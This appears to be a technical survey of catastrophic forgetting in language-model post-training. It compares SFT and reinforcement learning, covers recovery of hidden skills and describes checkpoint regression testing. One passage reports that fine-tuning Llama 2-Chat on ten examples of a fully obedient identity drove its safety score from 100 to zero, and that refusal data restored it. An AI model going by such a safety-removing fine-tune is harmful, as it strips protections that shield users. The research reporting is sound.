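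Self-SFT trains a model on its own correct responses, all written before training starts. According to the proof in *RL's Razor*, these responses come from the fully correct distribution closest to the original model. Self-SFT still caused severe forgetting, which challenges the simple explanation that outside text causes it. This may have happened because each prompt had at most five responses. Repeated training on so few can raise the probability of those exact wordings instead of reproducing the full range of correct answers. GRPO, in contrast, stops updating on a prompt once every response is correct.

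Iterative-SFT, in which the model generates new responses at the start of each pass over the data, matched or exceeded ordinary SFT's accuracy on the target task with mild forgetting or none. It closely resembles the rejection sampling in Llama 2's early rounds, which still produced a model that was worse at rhyming. New responses evidently don't protect every skill that the prompts or the selection of responses leave out.

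The learning rate, which sets the size of each update, complicates the comparison further. *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning* (2026) studied distillation, in which a student model learns to match a teacher's token probabilities. At equal learning rates, training on text that the student had not written caused less forgetting than on-policy training in nearly every comparison, but the learning rate mattered more. With forward KL, a lower rate prevented most forgetting and kept accuracy on the new task about the same. Chen and colleagues found that a lower rate also reduced forgetting in Self-SFT, but the model learned the new task less well, even with more passes. Distillation may avoid this trade-off because the teacher's probabilities carry more information than a single correct response.

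The advantage of on-policy training can also be very small. Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, trained Qwen3-8B on competitive programming and tested it on instruction following, difficult user requests, creative writing and general knowledge. Its average score on these tests fell from 43.5 before training to 41.8 with GRPO and 41.4 with SFT on correct solutions the same model had written with the help of feedback. Their on-policy method, SDPO, has the model reassess each token of its attempt after seeing feedback such as error messages. The model trained with SDPO scored 42.4 and also improved the most at programming.

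SFT retained more instruction-following ability than GRPO, scoring 83.7 against 82.2. Creative writing scores fell under every method, from 13.7 to 11.1 with SDPO, 10.8 with GRPO and 8.9 with SFT. A reward for passing code tests does not measure the quality of prose. GRPO lost only 1.7 points on average, but that average includes a drop of about a fifth in the writing score.

### Forgetting under reinforcement learning on newer tasks

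Most of these experiments train a model on one task and test abilities it had beforehand. Post-training in stages also requires a model to keep what it has just learned. In *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) test this with a benchmark called MRCL, in which models learn five tasks that combine images and text in a fixed order: medical images, navigation on a grid, geometry, picture puzzles and financial charts. The source datasets appeared between May and October 2025. Luo and colleagues argue that some earlier studies understated forgetting by using old datasets, which the models might already have seen in pretraining.

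The table shows average accuracy in percent for Qwen3-VL-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters. The last column leaves out financial charts because no later task made the model forget them. GSPO is a later variant of GRPO, and CPO adds a restriction on weight changes.

| Method | Just after learning each task | After all five tasks | Average loss on the first four |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 62.77 | 40.30 | 28.1 |
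| GRPO | 59.34 | 48.46 | 13.6 |
| GRPO with KL penalty | 58.67 | 52.15 | 8.2 |
| GSPO | 70.07 | 55.93 | 17.7 |
| CPO | 69.73 | 67.32 | 3.0 |

More than half of the accuracy lost under GRPO came from navigation. The model scored 46.14 percent on navigation after training on it, but only 11.03 percent after the later geometry stage, which was below the 20.77 percent it scored before any training. GRPO also weakened older abilities overall, reducing the average score on a set of outside benchmarks from 59.5 to 53.1 over all five stages. The score on a test of questions about real-world scenes fell from 68.2 to 47.6, while the score on a visual mathematics test rose from 56.9 to 65.1.

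These results show that reinforcement learning can cause heavy forgetting, but they don't contradict the finding that it usually causes less forgetting than SFT. They are also weak evidence about the size of that difference, because the SFT models learned to give answers without reasoning, while the reinforcement learning models reasoned step by step.

Nor does every sequence of tasks cause such losses. *Simple Recipe Works* (2026) trained robot-control models on one task after another and found little forgetting with reinforcement learning. Replacing it with SFT brought catastrophic forgetting. The outcome probably depends on how different the tasks are and how well the starting model can already do them. (Conflicts between particular kinds of reward also matter when a developer chooses the order of stages.)

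### A bound based on old-task text

Luo and colleagues derive a limit on how much performance a model can lose on an old task:

loss on the old task ≤ B · √(H · D / 2)

B is the range of the reward, so B = 1 if rewards run from 0 to 1. H is the maximum response length in tokens. D is the mean KL(old‖new) per token on old-task text, meaning old-task prompts with the old model's responses.

The proof starts from the fact that the expected reward can't change by more than B times the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two models give to any set of responses. Pinsker's inequality limits that distance to the square root of half the KL between whole responses, and that KL is the sum of the KL at each token, or H · D.

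With B = 1 and D = 0.0001, the bound for responses of up to 200 tokens is √(200 · 0.0001 / 2) = 0.1, so average reward can fall by at most 10 percentage points. At 20,000 tokens, a plausible length for a reasoning model, the same D gives a bound of 1, which is uninformative because a reward between 0 and 1 can't fall by more than 1. Guaranteeing a loss of at most 0.1 at this length would require D to be 100 times smaller. The bound covers the worst case, so a model with a larger D may still have kept the skill, since much of the KL could come from harmless changes in wording.

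Reinforcement learning usually computes its KL penalty on current prompts, so the penalty does not control D. For a small change to a single weight, the KL on a set of prompts is roughly half the weight's sensitivity on those prompts times the square of the change. Suppose a weight has a sensitivity of 0.01 on coding prompts and 100 on requests for verse. Changing it by 0.1 produces a KL of 0.00005 on code and 0.5 on verse, so a penalty computed on code would do little to prevent a change that greatly alters the poems.

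In the MRCL experiments, the ordinary penalty reduced the loss after each task but limited learning. It raised the 4-billion-parameter model's final accuracy but lowered the 2-billion-parameter model's from 44.29 to 42.32 percent. According to Lambert, several recent training recipes, including those for GLM-5 and Kimi K3, omit the penalty.

This also helps explain why KL on the new task predicted forgetting well in some experiments and poorly in others. When one model trains on one task, larger updates tend to change its behavior more on both new and old prompts, so KL on the new task and forgetting can both indicate the size of the update. The relationship between the two can change when the new task changes. Luo and colleagues argue that KL on the current task can be used to estimate forgetting only if the old and new tasks are similar enough.

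*On-Policy Replay for Continual Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) likewise aims to keep KL small on prompts from earlier tasks. Shenfeld and colleagues measured KL on the new task instead, because a general-purpose model has too many earlier tasks to list. A developer can still measure KL after each update on a saved sample of prompts for known skills, such as writing verse, but this gives no warning about skills missing from the sample.

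## Whether the skill is destroyed or only harder to bring out

If a model scores lower on a saved set of verse prompts, it now writes worse verse, but we can't tell why from the score alone. Later training may have changed the weights so much that they no longer hold what the model needs to find a rhyme, or the weights may still hold it but the model no longer uses it when asked for a poem.

If the ability is gone, restoring it should take about as much training as teaching it the first time. Rewording the request shouldn't help, and correct answers should be no more common than chance, however many responses one samples. If the ability is only hidden, a little training should restore it, even for cases outside the new training data. A different prompt may also work where the usual one fails, and correct answers may still appear among many samples.

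Sampling is the least decisive test. A model that solves a problem 2 percent of the time has a 73 percent chance of solving it at least once in 64 attempts. But after 64 failures in a row, we can conclude with 95 percent confidence only that the success rate is below about 4.6 percent.

### Other prompts and missing instructions

Kotha, Springer and Raghunathan proposed an early version of the second account in *Understanding Catastrophic Forgetting in Language Models via Implicit Inference* (2024). On their view, a model implicitly infers which task a prompt poses, and fine-tuning skews that inference without erasing the model's abilities. *Unveiling and Addressing Pseudo Forgetting in Large Language Models* (2024) describes a model that had learned several tasks in sequence. Asked to judge how two sentences relate logically, it answered "Health and Wellness", a topic label from a task it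 had learned later. It gave the right answer, "entailment", when the instruction included an irrelevant suffix.

For each task, the researchers took 100 questions that a model had answered correctly before the later training and wrongly after it. Adding suffixes to the questions brought back the correct answer for about 90 percent of them, far more than guessing among three labels would. But an automated search produced some of these suffixes, and one of the outputs it aimed for was part of a correct explanation, so the search may have contributed to some of the answers.

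Jiang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Refine Large Language Model Fine-tuning via Instruction Vector*, tested knowledge and instruction following separately. They fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2-Chat on six TRACE tasks in a row, then asked it questions from four general benchmarks in two forms. In the first, the model only had to continue a text such as "The capital city of Japan is", and in the second it had to follow an instruction, such as picking the number of the right option. Average accuracy rose by 1.93 points in the first form and fell by 10.24 in the second.

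They then looked for the internal signal that carries an instruction. They used prompts with worked examples to find the ten attention heads (components that move information between tokens) that most affected the answer, then summed the heads' average outputs to get an "instruction vector" for each task. On a common-sense benchmark, inserting this kind of signal raised accuracy on bare questions from 24 to 68 percent, and removing it from a model that did well cut accuracy from 52 percent to zero. Fine-tuning had changed the vectors only slightly, and adding them back restored the model's ability to follow the corresponding instructions.

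Worked examples in the prompt usually make a task clearer, but here they lowered the fine-tuned model's accuracy by 14.67 points compared with the question alone. This result fits the hidden-ability account less well, and it suggests that a hidden skill may not respond to a better prompt. Jiang and colleagues also tested only one model, and *Unlocking the Power of Function Vectors for Characterizing and Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting*, a 2025 study of several models, found that forgetting depends heavily on the model.

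### Facts that disappear within 150 steps

Invented facts make a cleaner test than skills, because a model can't use general ability to work out a fictitious person's birthday. Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, trained a model from scratch on made-up biographies of 100,000 people and then taught it to answer questions about them. Next they trained it on questions about 20,000 new people. Within 150 steps, accuracy on the old questions fell from nearly 100 percent to about 10 percent.

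To see whether the facts had survived, the researchers retrained copies of the model on half of the old questions and tested them on the other half. Copies from the first 150 steps of the new training got nearly everything right, and one from the end still got 96 percent. The retraining data did not contain the tested answers, so the weights must have held them. However, the retraining used a lot of data, since the full set of old questions was very large.

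In a second experiment, Zheng and colleagues trained Llama 2-Chat on ten examples that gave it a new, fully obedient identity, and its safety score on a set of harmful requests fell from 100 percent to zero. Training on ten harmful requests, each with a refusal written by the original model, brought the score back to about 99 percent. But a model that had learned to refuse everything would also score well, because the test contained only harmful requests.

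Two studies from late 2026 explain how facts can vanish so quickly and why they don't stay recoverable forever. As a made-up example, suppose the model has to name someone's hometown. It scores Boston, the right answer, at 5, another city from the old biographies at 3, and a city from the new biographies at 2. If training adds 4 points to every city in the new biographies, the new city wins with 6, although Boston still beats the other old city. Removing those 4 points makes Boston the top answer again. If training had also lowered Boston's score to 1, removing them would not bring Boston back.

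Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, found both kinds of change in a small model trained on biographies. At the worst point the model recalled only 12 percent of the old facts, but for 86 percent of them it still ranked the right answer first among the answers used in that group of old biographies. Recall then partly recovered without any old data, because the shift common to the old facts shrank once the model had learned the new facts one by one. But the changes specific to each old fact kept accumulating, and recall slowly declined again.

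Palit and colleagues saw the same pattern in OLMo 2 1B, an open pretrained model. While it learned about 250 invented people, its recall of 422 older facts fell from 87 percent to 28 percent, then rose to 38 percent. Training on real products and their manufacturers lowered recall more gradually, to 55 percent after 400 steps, with no recovery. Palit and colleagues think this happened because the shift remained useful, since the kind of product helps predict the kind of manufacturer. Further training may therefore bring old knowledge back or keep it hidden, depending on what the new data have in common.

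Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, measured when a model starts to lose an ability it has already stopped showing. They trained a small model on English and French text, then on English alone. The model stopped writing French well before its internal representations of French began to decay, which happened after about 100 steps of English-only training. Until then, putting French back into the training data restored the model's French at once, but afterwards the model relearned it much less readily.

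In a parallel experiment with an artificial grammar, the time until the behavior disappeared was inversely proportional to the learning rate, while the time until the representations decayed was inversely proportional to its square. The training data pushes the behavior consistently in one direction, but the representations decay because of random differences between batches, which partly cancel out. Cutting the learning rate to a third therefore makes the behavior take three times as long to disappear and the representations nine times as long to decay, which leaves more training steps during which the lost behavior is easy to repair. It is unclear how far this carries over to large models. In coding models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, Luo, Lee and colleagues found a similar separation only in some cases.

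### Right answers that come and go

These experiments all use SFT. Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Sampling for Forgotten Reasoning in LLMs*, included reinforcement learning and looked for answers that appear during training and later vanish, which they call temporal forgetting. They trained three Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters on 4,000 math problems, using GRPO or SFT, and saved eight checkpoints per run. Then they counted the test questions that some checkpoint had answered correctly and the last one got wrong. On three benchmarks, these made up between 6.4 and 56.1 percent of the questions. (The abstract calls these percentages of the final errors, but the definition and the results use all questions.)

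The highest figures, 38.9 percent and above, come from GPQA, a science test with four options per question, and are weak evidence of forgetting. A model that guessed independently at each of eight checkpoints would get 65 percent of the questions right at some earlier checkpoint and wrong at the last. On the two math benchmarks, where the model has to write the answer itself, the figures ranged from 6.4 to 29.8 percent.

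*Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues, 2025) gives a formula for estimating how many right answers would turn wrong through guessing alone. DeepScaleR-1.5B, a reasoning model that Li and colleagues tested, got 15.7 percent of GPQA questions wrong that its starting model had got right. By the formula, given the two models' accuracies, guessing accounts for 13.6 of those points, which leaves about 2. Harmon and colleagues add that even the corrected figure may reflect knowledge that is harder to bring out. They found that a model specialized for code might answer "Who was the president of the US?" and then continue with code, which made the answer hard to extract. Including a few examples in the prompt reduced the problem.

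Li and colleagues also drew 64 answers per problem by rotating through the eight checkpoints. On the 30 problems of AIME 2024, a math competition, this raised the share of problems with at least one right answer by more than 19 percentage points, or about six problems, compared with drawing all 64 from the last checkpoint. The additional solutions, which they describe as forgotten and recovered, came from older weights. The last checkpoint did not produce them in 64 attempts, which is weak evidence that it had lost them.

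Shen and colleagues report a similar loss under GRPO. In mathematics and programming, the models' success on a single attempt rose, but their chance of solving a problem at least once in 64 attempts fell below that of the starting model. On cryptarithms, puzzles in which letters stand for digits, the trained model solved 31.8 percent whether it had one attempt or 64. Its average success rate was 0.2 points below the best it had reached on each puzzle, so any solutions it lost must have been ones it rarely found. When training replayed old correct solutions, the model solved 58.6 percent on a single attempt.

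A drop in reward over a long training run can also come partly from lost ability and partly from a simpler fault in the output. *Arctic-SWE* (2026) followed a software agent through reinforcement learning and retested it on tasks it had not seen since before step 350. By step 500, its average reward on one set of these tasks had fallen from about 0.95 to 0.85. Attempts that ended in an invalid format or ran too long, each scored −1, had risen from 3 to 28 out of 1,200. If those 25 extra attempts would otherwise have earned the average reward, they account for about 0.04 of the 0.10 drop. A developer could probably fix the formatting without teaching the agent anything about software.

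### Repair by editing the weights

A developer who has kept the old checkpoint may not need to retrain the model to recover a lost skill. In *Spectral Unforgetting*, Abro and Tahir (2026) fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on medical questions, and its score on the GSM8K math problems fell from 93.0 to 1.1 percent. They then subtracted the old weights from the new ones and decomposed each matrix of differences into components of decreasing strength. They discarded the components below a threshold taken from random-matrix theory and added the rest to the old weights.

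This edit reversed 87.6 percent of the drop in the GSM8K score. Across 30 cases in which fine-tuning had lowered a benchmark score by at least 3 points, the edit reversed 80.9 percent of the drop on average, while the models kept 97.3 percent of their accuracy on the new tasks. Abro and Tahir conclude that much of the damage is noise left over from training, separate from what the model learned.

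Palit and colleagues did almost the opposite, removing only the strongest component of each weight change in OLMo. At the worst point of the collapse, this raised recall of the old facts from 28 to 77 percent. After 400 steps, it raised recall of the old facts from 38 to 70 percent but cut recall of the new facts from 90 to 40 percent. The two studies differ in model, data and length of training, so both results may hold in their own settings, but neither is enough to establish a general rule about which part of an update causes the forgetting.

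Both edits also need the old checkpoint. Discarding part of a weight change restores the old weights in that part, and restoring all of them would bring back every old skill, however thoroughly training had erased it. The edits therefore prove that a developer can undo much of the damage while keeping some or most of the new learning, but not that the fine-tuned weights alone still hold the skill.

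### What quick recovery proves

The best evidence for a hidden ability is recovery on material that the retraining did not contain, as in Zheng and colleagues' biographies. For a general skill, the test also needs a comparison with a model that never learned the skill in post-training. Suppose retraining on a hundred rhymed poems restores Llama 2-Chat's ability to rhyme. The skill may have survived, or pretraining may have taught the model so much about the sounds of words that any version of it could learn to rhyme from a hundred poems. Training a checkpoint saved before post-training introduced any rhymed poems on the same hundred examples would help distinguish these explanations. If that checkpoint learns just as fast, the quick recovery isn't evidence that the skill survived the later rounds.

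Recovery can be partial, and it shows only what the model could do when it was tested. Failure to recover a skill is weak evidence that the skill was destroyed, since a different prompt or more examples might have worked.

A developer can estimate how hard a skill will be to restore by fine-tuning a copy of the model on a few dozen examples and testing it on others. If the skill returns, adding a small number of such examples to the next round may be enough. A later stage sometimes restores part of a skill even without them, as when DPO follows SFT. If the skill doesn't return, the developer may need much more of the original data or an earlier checkpoint to serve as a teacher. Delaying the repair is risky, because a skill that is easy to restore after one round may have decayed by the third.

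The distinction matters much less to a user. Someone who wants a rhymed birthday poem from a hosted chatbot usually makes one ordinary request and reads one response. They can't retrain the model, and they are unlikely to discover that adding a few irrelevant words to the end of the request would have made the poem rhyme.

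## How much is lost when models are fine-tuned in sequence

Most measurements of forgetting check only whether a model's answers got worse, which is all a user would notice. In 2023, two research groups measured forgetting this way in models that learned one task after another, and both found large losses. Hou and colleagues still rely on those results in their 2026 survey.

### Two early task sequences

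In *An Empirical Study of Catastrophic Forgetting in Large Language Models*, Luo, Yang and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned models with 1 to 7 billion parameters on five writing tasks in a fixed order: simplifying text, replying with empathy, writing questions, explaining how two sentences relate, and composing headlines under constraints such as including a given word. Each stage used only data for its own task. The researchers then tested the models on abilities that none of the tasks had trained.

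The largest BLOOMZ model, which had already been through SFT on many kinds of instructions, fell from 33.1 to 25.6 percent on MMLU, a test of four-option questions in 57 subjects. Its reading comprehension score fell from 48.8 to 33.1 percent. LLaMA-7B, without such SFT, fell from 37.3 to 24.1 percent on MMLU. Alpaca, the same model after SFT on 52,000 varied instructions, fell less, from 39.3 to 29.9 percent.

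Larger models lost more. The smallest BLOOMZ model, with 1.1 billion parameters, dropped only from 27.2 to 23.8 percent on MMLU, but it had started only slightly above the 25 percent expected from guessing on four-option questions. Luo, Yang and colleagues suggest that the larger models lost more because they started higher and models of every size ended near the guessing level.

*TRACE* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) uses harder tasks and starts from finished chat models. Its benchmark has eight tasks with 5,000 training examples each. According to *Analytic Subspace Routing* (2025), they are usually trained in this order: opinions in Chinese social media posts, statements by US central bankers, summaries of city council meetings, Python code, school science, two sets of arithmetic problems, and simplified German news articles. The table shows scores for two sizes of Llama 2-Chat before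 and after all eight tasks.

| Test | 7B before | 7B after | 13B before | 13B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (knowledge) | 46.6 | 46.4 | 54.6 | 41.9 |
| GSM8K (mathematics) | 26.1 | 3.5 | 43.1 | 2.1 |
| BBH (reasoning) | 40.2 | 30.1 | 49.7 | 19.5 |
| TyDiQA (multilingual questions) | 23.5 | 33.2 | 27.7 | 32.3 |
| BoolQ (reading comprehension) | 70.6 | 77.9 | 81.5 | 82.1 |
| PIQA (common sense) | 76.2 | 76.5 | 78.2 | 77.2 |

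The smaller model's average fell by 2.6 points, because gains on multilingual questions and reading comprehension offset much of the loss in mathematics and reasoning. The larger model's average fell by 13.3 points. The paper's abstract gives the larger model's starting score in mathematics as 28.8 percent, but the detailed results give 43.1 percent. The score expected from guessing can't explain why the larger model lost more here, because the larger model ended well below the smaller one on both MMLU and BBH.

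The form of the training answers probably contributed a lot to the collapse in mathematics. TRACE's arithmetic answers are bare numbers, whereas a GSM8K problem usually takes several written steps. Wang and colleagues noticed that the reasoning score rose after the school science task, whose answers include explanations, and fell after the other tasks. They then had GPT-4 add reasoning to all the training answers. Trained on these answers, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 12.7 points higher on GSM8K than it did after ordinary sequential training. The smaller training set, with only 500 examples per task, may also have helped.

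Wang and colleagues also tried replay, mixing in 10 percent of the earlier data and some general instructions. This raised the smaller model's final average on the eight tasks from 48.7 to 55.5 percent. But its GSM8K score stayed at 3.0 percent, presumably because the replayed data contained little worked mathematics. Safety changed little in these experiments, since GPT-4 rated most of the new responses as ties with the old ones. Hou and colleagues, however, list safety among TRACE's losses.

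Later work changed how these losses are interpreted more than their measured size. Jiang and colleagues found that a model trained on TRACE tasks had mostly kept its knowledge but followed instructions less well. TRACE's scoring can also exaggerate losses on its eight tasks. According to *SAE-FD* (2026), which still uses TRACE, an answer on four of them counts only if it matches the reference exactly. A model that has learned to write "The answer is 12" instead of "12" gets no credit.

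### Counting answers that flip

Averages also hide losses within a single test when a model learns some answers and forgets others. Harmon and colleagues point out that remembering one US president does not make up for forgetting another, so they compare a model's answers to each item before and after training. They define forgetting as the share of all items that went from right to wrong, and backward transfer as the share that went from wrong to right.

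Guessing produces such flips too, so Harmon and colleagues subtract the number they expect from chance. They assume that a model either knows an answer or picks evenly among the k options. If a₀ and a₁ are its accuracies before and after training, then

chance flips = (1 − a₀) · (1 − a₁) / (k − 1)

The same amount comes off forgetting and backward transfer, and a negative result counts as zero.

Suppose accuracy on four-option questions falls from 80 to 70 percent, with 14 percent of the items flipping from right to wrong and 4 percent from wrong to right. A guess among four options is wrong three times as often as it is right, so the 20 percent of wrong answers before training imply that another 6.7 percent were right by luck. Since 30 percent of the answers are wrong after training, chance should turn 0.067 · 0.30, or 2 percent, of the items from right to wrong. By the same reasoning, 10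 percent of the answers after training are right by luck, so chance should turn 0.20 · 0.10, also 2 percent, from wrong to right. Subtracting these chance flips gives a corrected forgetting of 12 percent and a corrected backward transfer of 2 percent, and the difference still equals the 10-point drop in accuracy.

Harmon and colleagues give a shorter example with the same accuracies, in which raw forgetting of 10 percent shrinks to "about 6%", although their formula gives 8 percent.

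They also calculate the most a model could forget, which is the share of answers it really knew at the start:

maximum forgetting = (k · a₀ − 1) / (k − 1)

In the example this is 73.3 percent, so the model lost about a sixth of what it knew. Applied to the early result on model size, the same formula shows that the largest BLOOMZ model actually knew about 10.8 percent of the MMLU answers before the five writing tasks, and the smallest knew only 2.9 percent.

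The correction is rough because it applies the overall error rate after training to every lucky answer, but a model that had to guess before will often have to guess again. If it still had to guess on all the same questions, 75 percent of the lucky answers would turn wrong, which is 5 percent of the items rather than 2. Corrected forgetting would then be 9 percent, and there would be no evidence of backward transfer. But a model that tends to repeat its old guesses produces fewer chance flips than the formula predicts.

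### Losses and gains in released models

Harmon and colleagues applied these measures to nearly 30 combinations of model and training, mostly released models, on 12 public benchmarks. They compared each model with the checkpoint it started from. The table shows selected results from the October 2025 version of the study, given as corrected totals in percent of all items. The R1 Distill models were trained on text generated by DeepSeek R1, and the other reasoning models were also trained to work through problems at length.

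| Type of training | Model | Forgetting | Backward transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction tuning | Qwen2.5 3B | 8.5 | 10.5 |
| Instruction tuning | Qwen2.5 32B | 6.7 | 8.2 |
| Instruction tuning | Llama 3.1 8B | 10.8 | 11.4 |
| Reasoning, from a pretrained model | R1 Distill Llama 8B | 9.3 | 15.4 |
| Reasoning, from a pretrained model | QwQ 32B | 5.4 | 10.3 |
| Reasoning, small dataset | s1.1 7B | 7.7 | 9.1 |
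| Reasoning, small dataset | s1.1 32B | 3.9 | 6.2 |
| Reasoning, large dataset | OpenThinker3 7B | 8.4 | 9.7 |
| Reasoning, large dataset | Nemotron Code Reasoning 7B | 17.7 | 6.7 |
| Reasoning, large dataset | OpenMath2 8B | 28.8 | 4.2 |
| Reinforcement learning on reasoning | INTELLECT-2 32B | 1.3 | 1.4 |

In the 2026 conference version, Harmon and colleagues call forgetting between 10 and 20 percent moderate. Most totals fall below that range, and most models gained more answers than they lost. INTELLECT-2 hardly changed, so its figures give some idea of how many flips remain after the correction even when training has little effect.

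Both losses and gains varied widely by subject. Instruction tuning made Llama 3.1 8B lose 25.3 percent of the items in the culture category and 20.6 percent in the knowledge category, but only 7.3 percent in mathematics, where the model also gained 19.3 percent. Reasoning training widened the contrast, with R1 Distill Llama gaining 35.0 percent in mathematics and 28.9 percent in logic but losing 29.0 percent in culture.

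The names of these categories are broader than the tasks in them. The culture category consists of two BBH tasks, one about sports and one about movie recommendations. The knowledge category covers general facts, but it also includes counting objects and answering questions about short stories. The results show that losses can be concentrated in some categories, but they are weak evidence that post-training erodes knowledge of culture in general.

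The item counts also show changes that an average would miss. After instruction tuning, Qwen2.5 32B newly failed 8.6 percent of the items in the language category and newly passed 8.3 percent, so its average barely moved even though its result changed on about one item in six.

Larger models generally forgot less, contrary to the findings of both 2023 studies. After instruction tuning, the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model forgot about 17 percent of what it had known, and the 32-billion-parameter model forgot about 9 percent. For s1.1, the loss fell from about 12 percent at 7 billion parameters to about 5 percent at 32 billion. These comparisons keep the model family and the type of training roughly constant, whereas the low figures for large models elsewhere in the table could partly reflect better data.

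The heaviest losses came from narrow training. OpenMath2 forgot 17.1 percent of the items even in mathematics, its own subject, and gained only 6.9 percent. The form of the answers may again explain part of the loss. Besides putting answers inside code, some of the code-trained models gave a number when the test asked for the letter of an option. The conference version therefore also uses a language model to judge such answers.

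Prompting also affects the gains. Pretrained models received a few worked examples before each question, while assistants received only an instruction. Harmon and colleagues conclude that much of the backward transfer reflects better instruction following rather than new knowledge or ability.

The study can also miss the loss of a skill that one round of post-training teaches and a later round erases. Comparing the pretrained model with the final assistant will show no loss, because neither model has the skill. Only the comparisons that start from an assistant could reveal it, and the 12 benchmarks don't test whether a model can write verse.

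### Why task sequences show larger losses

Llama 2-Chat lost 23 to 41 points in mathematics on TRACE, while instruction tuning made the Qwen2.5 models forget 4 to 8 percent of the mathematics items. The real gap is even wider, because the TRACE figures are net changes, while the Qwen2.5 figures count losses without subtracting gains. Overall, those Qwen2.5 models got better at mathematics.

Newer models still lose earlier skills when fine-tuned in sequence. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) reports that a Qwen3 model lost an average of 18.5 points on earlier tasks by the end of a sequence. Training on medical questions alone lowered its GSM8K score by 32.5 points, to 44.1 percent. *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that SFT on particular skills lowered general capability scores by an average of 33.2 points.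 Since recent models can still lose this much, differences in how much models forget must come largely from how developers train them.

Training on tasks in sequence rather than all at once explains surprisingly little of the loss. In *Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Naturally Mitigates Forgetting in Continual Post-Training* (2025), SFT on one task after another lowered a model's score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, from 47.5 to 30.6 percent. Training on all the tasks at once still lowered it by 14.3 points, about 85 percent as much, because mixing the tasks could not protect abilities that none of them exercised.

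Broader training data partly protects earlier skills. When Luo, Yang and colleagues added 10,000 general instructions to their writing tasks, LLaMA-7B ended at 30 percent on the humanities part of MMLU, compared with 26.8 percent without them and 34.7 percent before training. Among the released models, OpenThinker3, which was trained on several domains, forgot less than half as much as the code model of the same size. A laboratory's instruction data covers far more kinds of request than eight tasks do, including many that resemble the test questions.

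Even within a narrow dataset, the choice of examples affects how much a model forgets. The Qwen3 researchers repeated their sequence using only examples that produced moderate gradients. The medical stage then lowered the GSM8K score by 2.5 points instead of 32.5, and the average drop on earlier tasks shrank from 18.5 points to 4.3.

Researchers can also cause large losses in older skills by choosing training settings based only on the new task. Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026), in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, trained Qwen2.5-7B to use software tools and compared two sets of SFT settings. Lowering the learning rate and the batch size (the number of examples per update) reduced the tool-use score by 1.03 points but preserved 9.27 points more on a set of older abilities. With a fixed number of passes over the data, smaller batches allow more updates, so the model can still learn at a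 lower learning rate.

The model was trained first on science questions and then on tool use. With more aggressive settings, it scored 64.26 percent on tool use but lost much of its ability to answer science questions. The same adjustment, using gentler settings in the second stage, let it learn tool use and keep that ability.

Chen and colleagues had found the heaviest forgetting under SFT when they trained Llama 3.1 8B on knowledge questions. Joshi and colleagues also reran this case with different settings, and SFT matched GRPO's gain on those questions with essentially no loss of other abilities. This weakens the earlier evidence that SFT causes more forgetting because it trains on text the model didn't write, although the on-policy method that Joshi and colleagues tested still worked across a wider range of settings.

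A lower learning rate does not always reduce forgetting. In *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026), one pass of SFT on reasoning lowered the instruction-following score of Qwen3-14B-Base from 64.2 percent to 54.3 percent at the higher of two rates, and to 40.5 percent at the lower one. The model also learned less mathematics at the lower rate. A second pass made up much of the shortfall in mathematics but left instruction following at 41.6 percent. The model had only been pretrained, so the results may not apply to finished assistants.

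Results from continued pretraining on recent text also suggest a limit to what tuning the training settings can achieve. *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs* (2026) found that average scores stayed flat or rose, but even the models that adapted most readily gave wrong answers to 9 to 16 percent of the true-or-false questions they had originally got right. Gains and losses both rose with the learning rate, and no setting combined large gains with almost no forgetting. But guessing may account for many of the new errors. If accuracy is 70 percent before and after training, the formula predicts that chance alone would turn about 13 percent of the right answers into wrong ones.

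Model size probably matters less than data or training settings. Most fine-tuning sequences in academic studies use models with fewer than 15 billion parameters. Harmon and colleagues found less forgetting in larger models, but Thede, Winzeck and colleagues (2026), in *CapTrack*, found no consistent effect of size across seven models with up to 80 billion parameters.

Selection also makes losses look smaller in released models than in studies of forgetting. A developer normally tests several checkpoints and would be unlikely to release one that had lost 40 points in mathematics, whereas a study of forgetting reports such a result as its main finding. This selection mainly protects the abilities that the developer tests. *Beyond Reasoning Gains*, by Phan, Yang and colleagues, found that open-source reasoning models had become worse at core skills such as perception. It warns that long reinforcement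 learning on checkable problems carries this risk unless developers take steps to prevent forgetting.

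## Tracking regressions capability by capability

A developer can hold back a damaged checkpoint only if tests reveal the damage. An overall score often hides it, because gains in some skills cancel losses in others. The usual solution is to sort a fixed set of test items by capability, run it on the old and new checkpoints, and compare the results for each capability.

### A paired comparison of two checkpoints

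Only the weights should differ between the old checkpoint's run and the new one's, so the prompts, any worked examples in them, the length limit, the sampling temperature and the grading method all have to stay the same. Otherwise a stricter grader, for example, could make the new checkpoint look worse when its answers are just as good. At temperatures above zero, a model's answers also vary from run to run, so it helps to run the old checkpoint twice and count how many results change even with the same weights.

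A hypothetical test suite covers ten capabilities with 100 items each. One capability is writing rhymed verse, which a program checks.

| | Old checkpoint right | New checkpoint right | Right to wrong | Wrong to right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rhymed verse | 80 of 100 | 66 of 100 | 18 | 4 |
| Nine other capabilities | 620 of 900 | 634 of 900 | 60 | 74 |
| Whole suite | 700 of 1,000 | 700 of 1,000 | 78 | 78 |

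The average is 70 percent both times, although the new checkpoint fails 14 more of the 100 requests for verse.

McNemar's test, the standard test for paired right-or-wrong results, checks whether such a loss could be chance. It uses only the items whose result changed. If the update had no real effect on verse, each changed item would be as likely to get better as to get worse, like a coin toss. Here 22 items changed and only 4 got better. The probability of 4 or fewer heads in 22 tosses is

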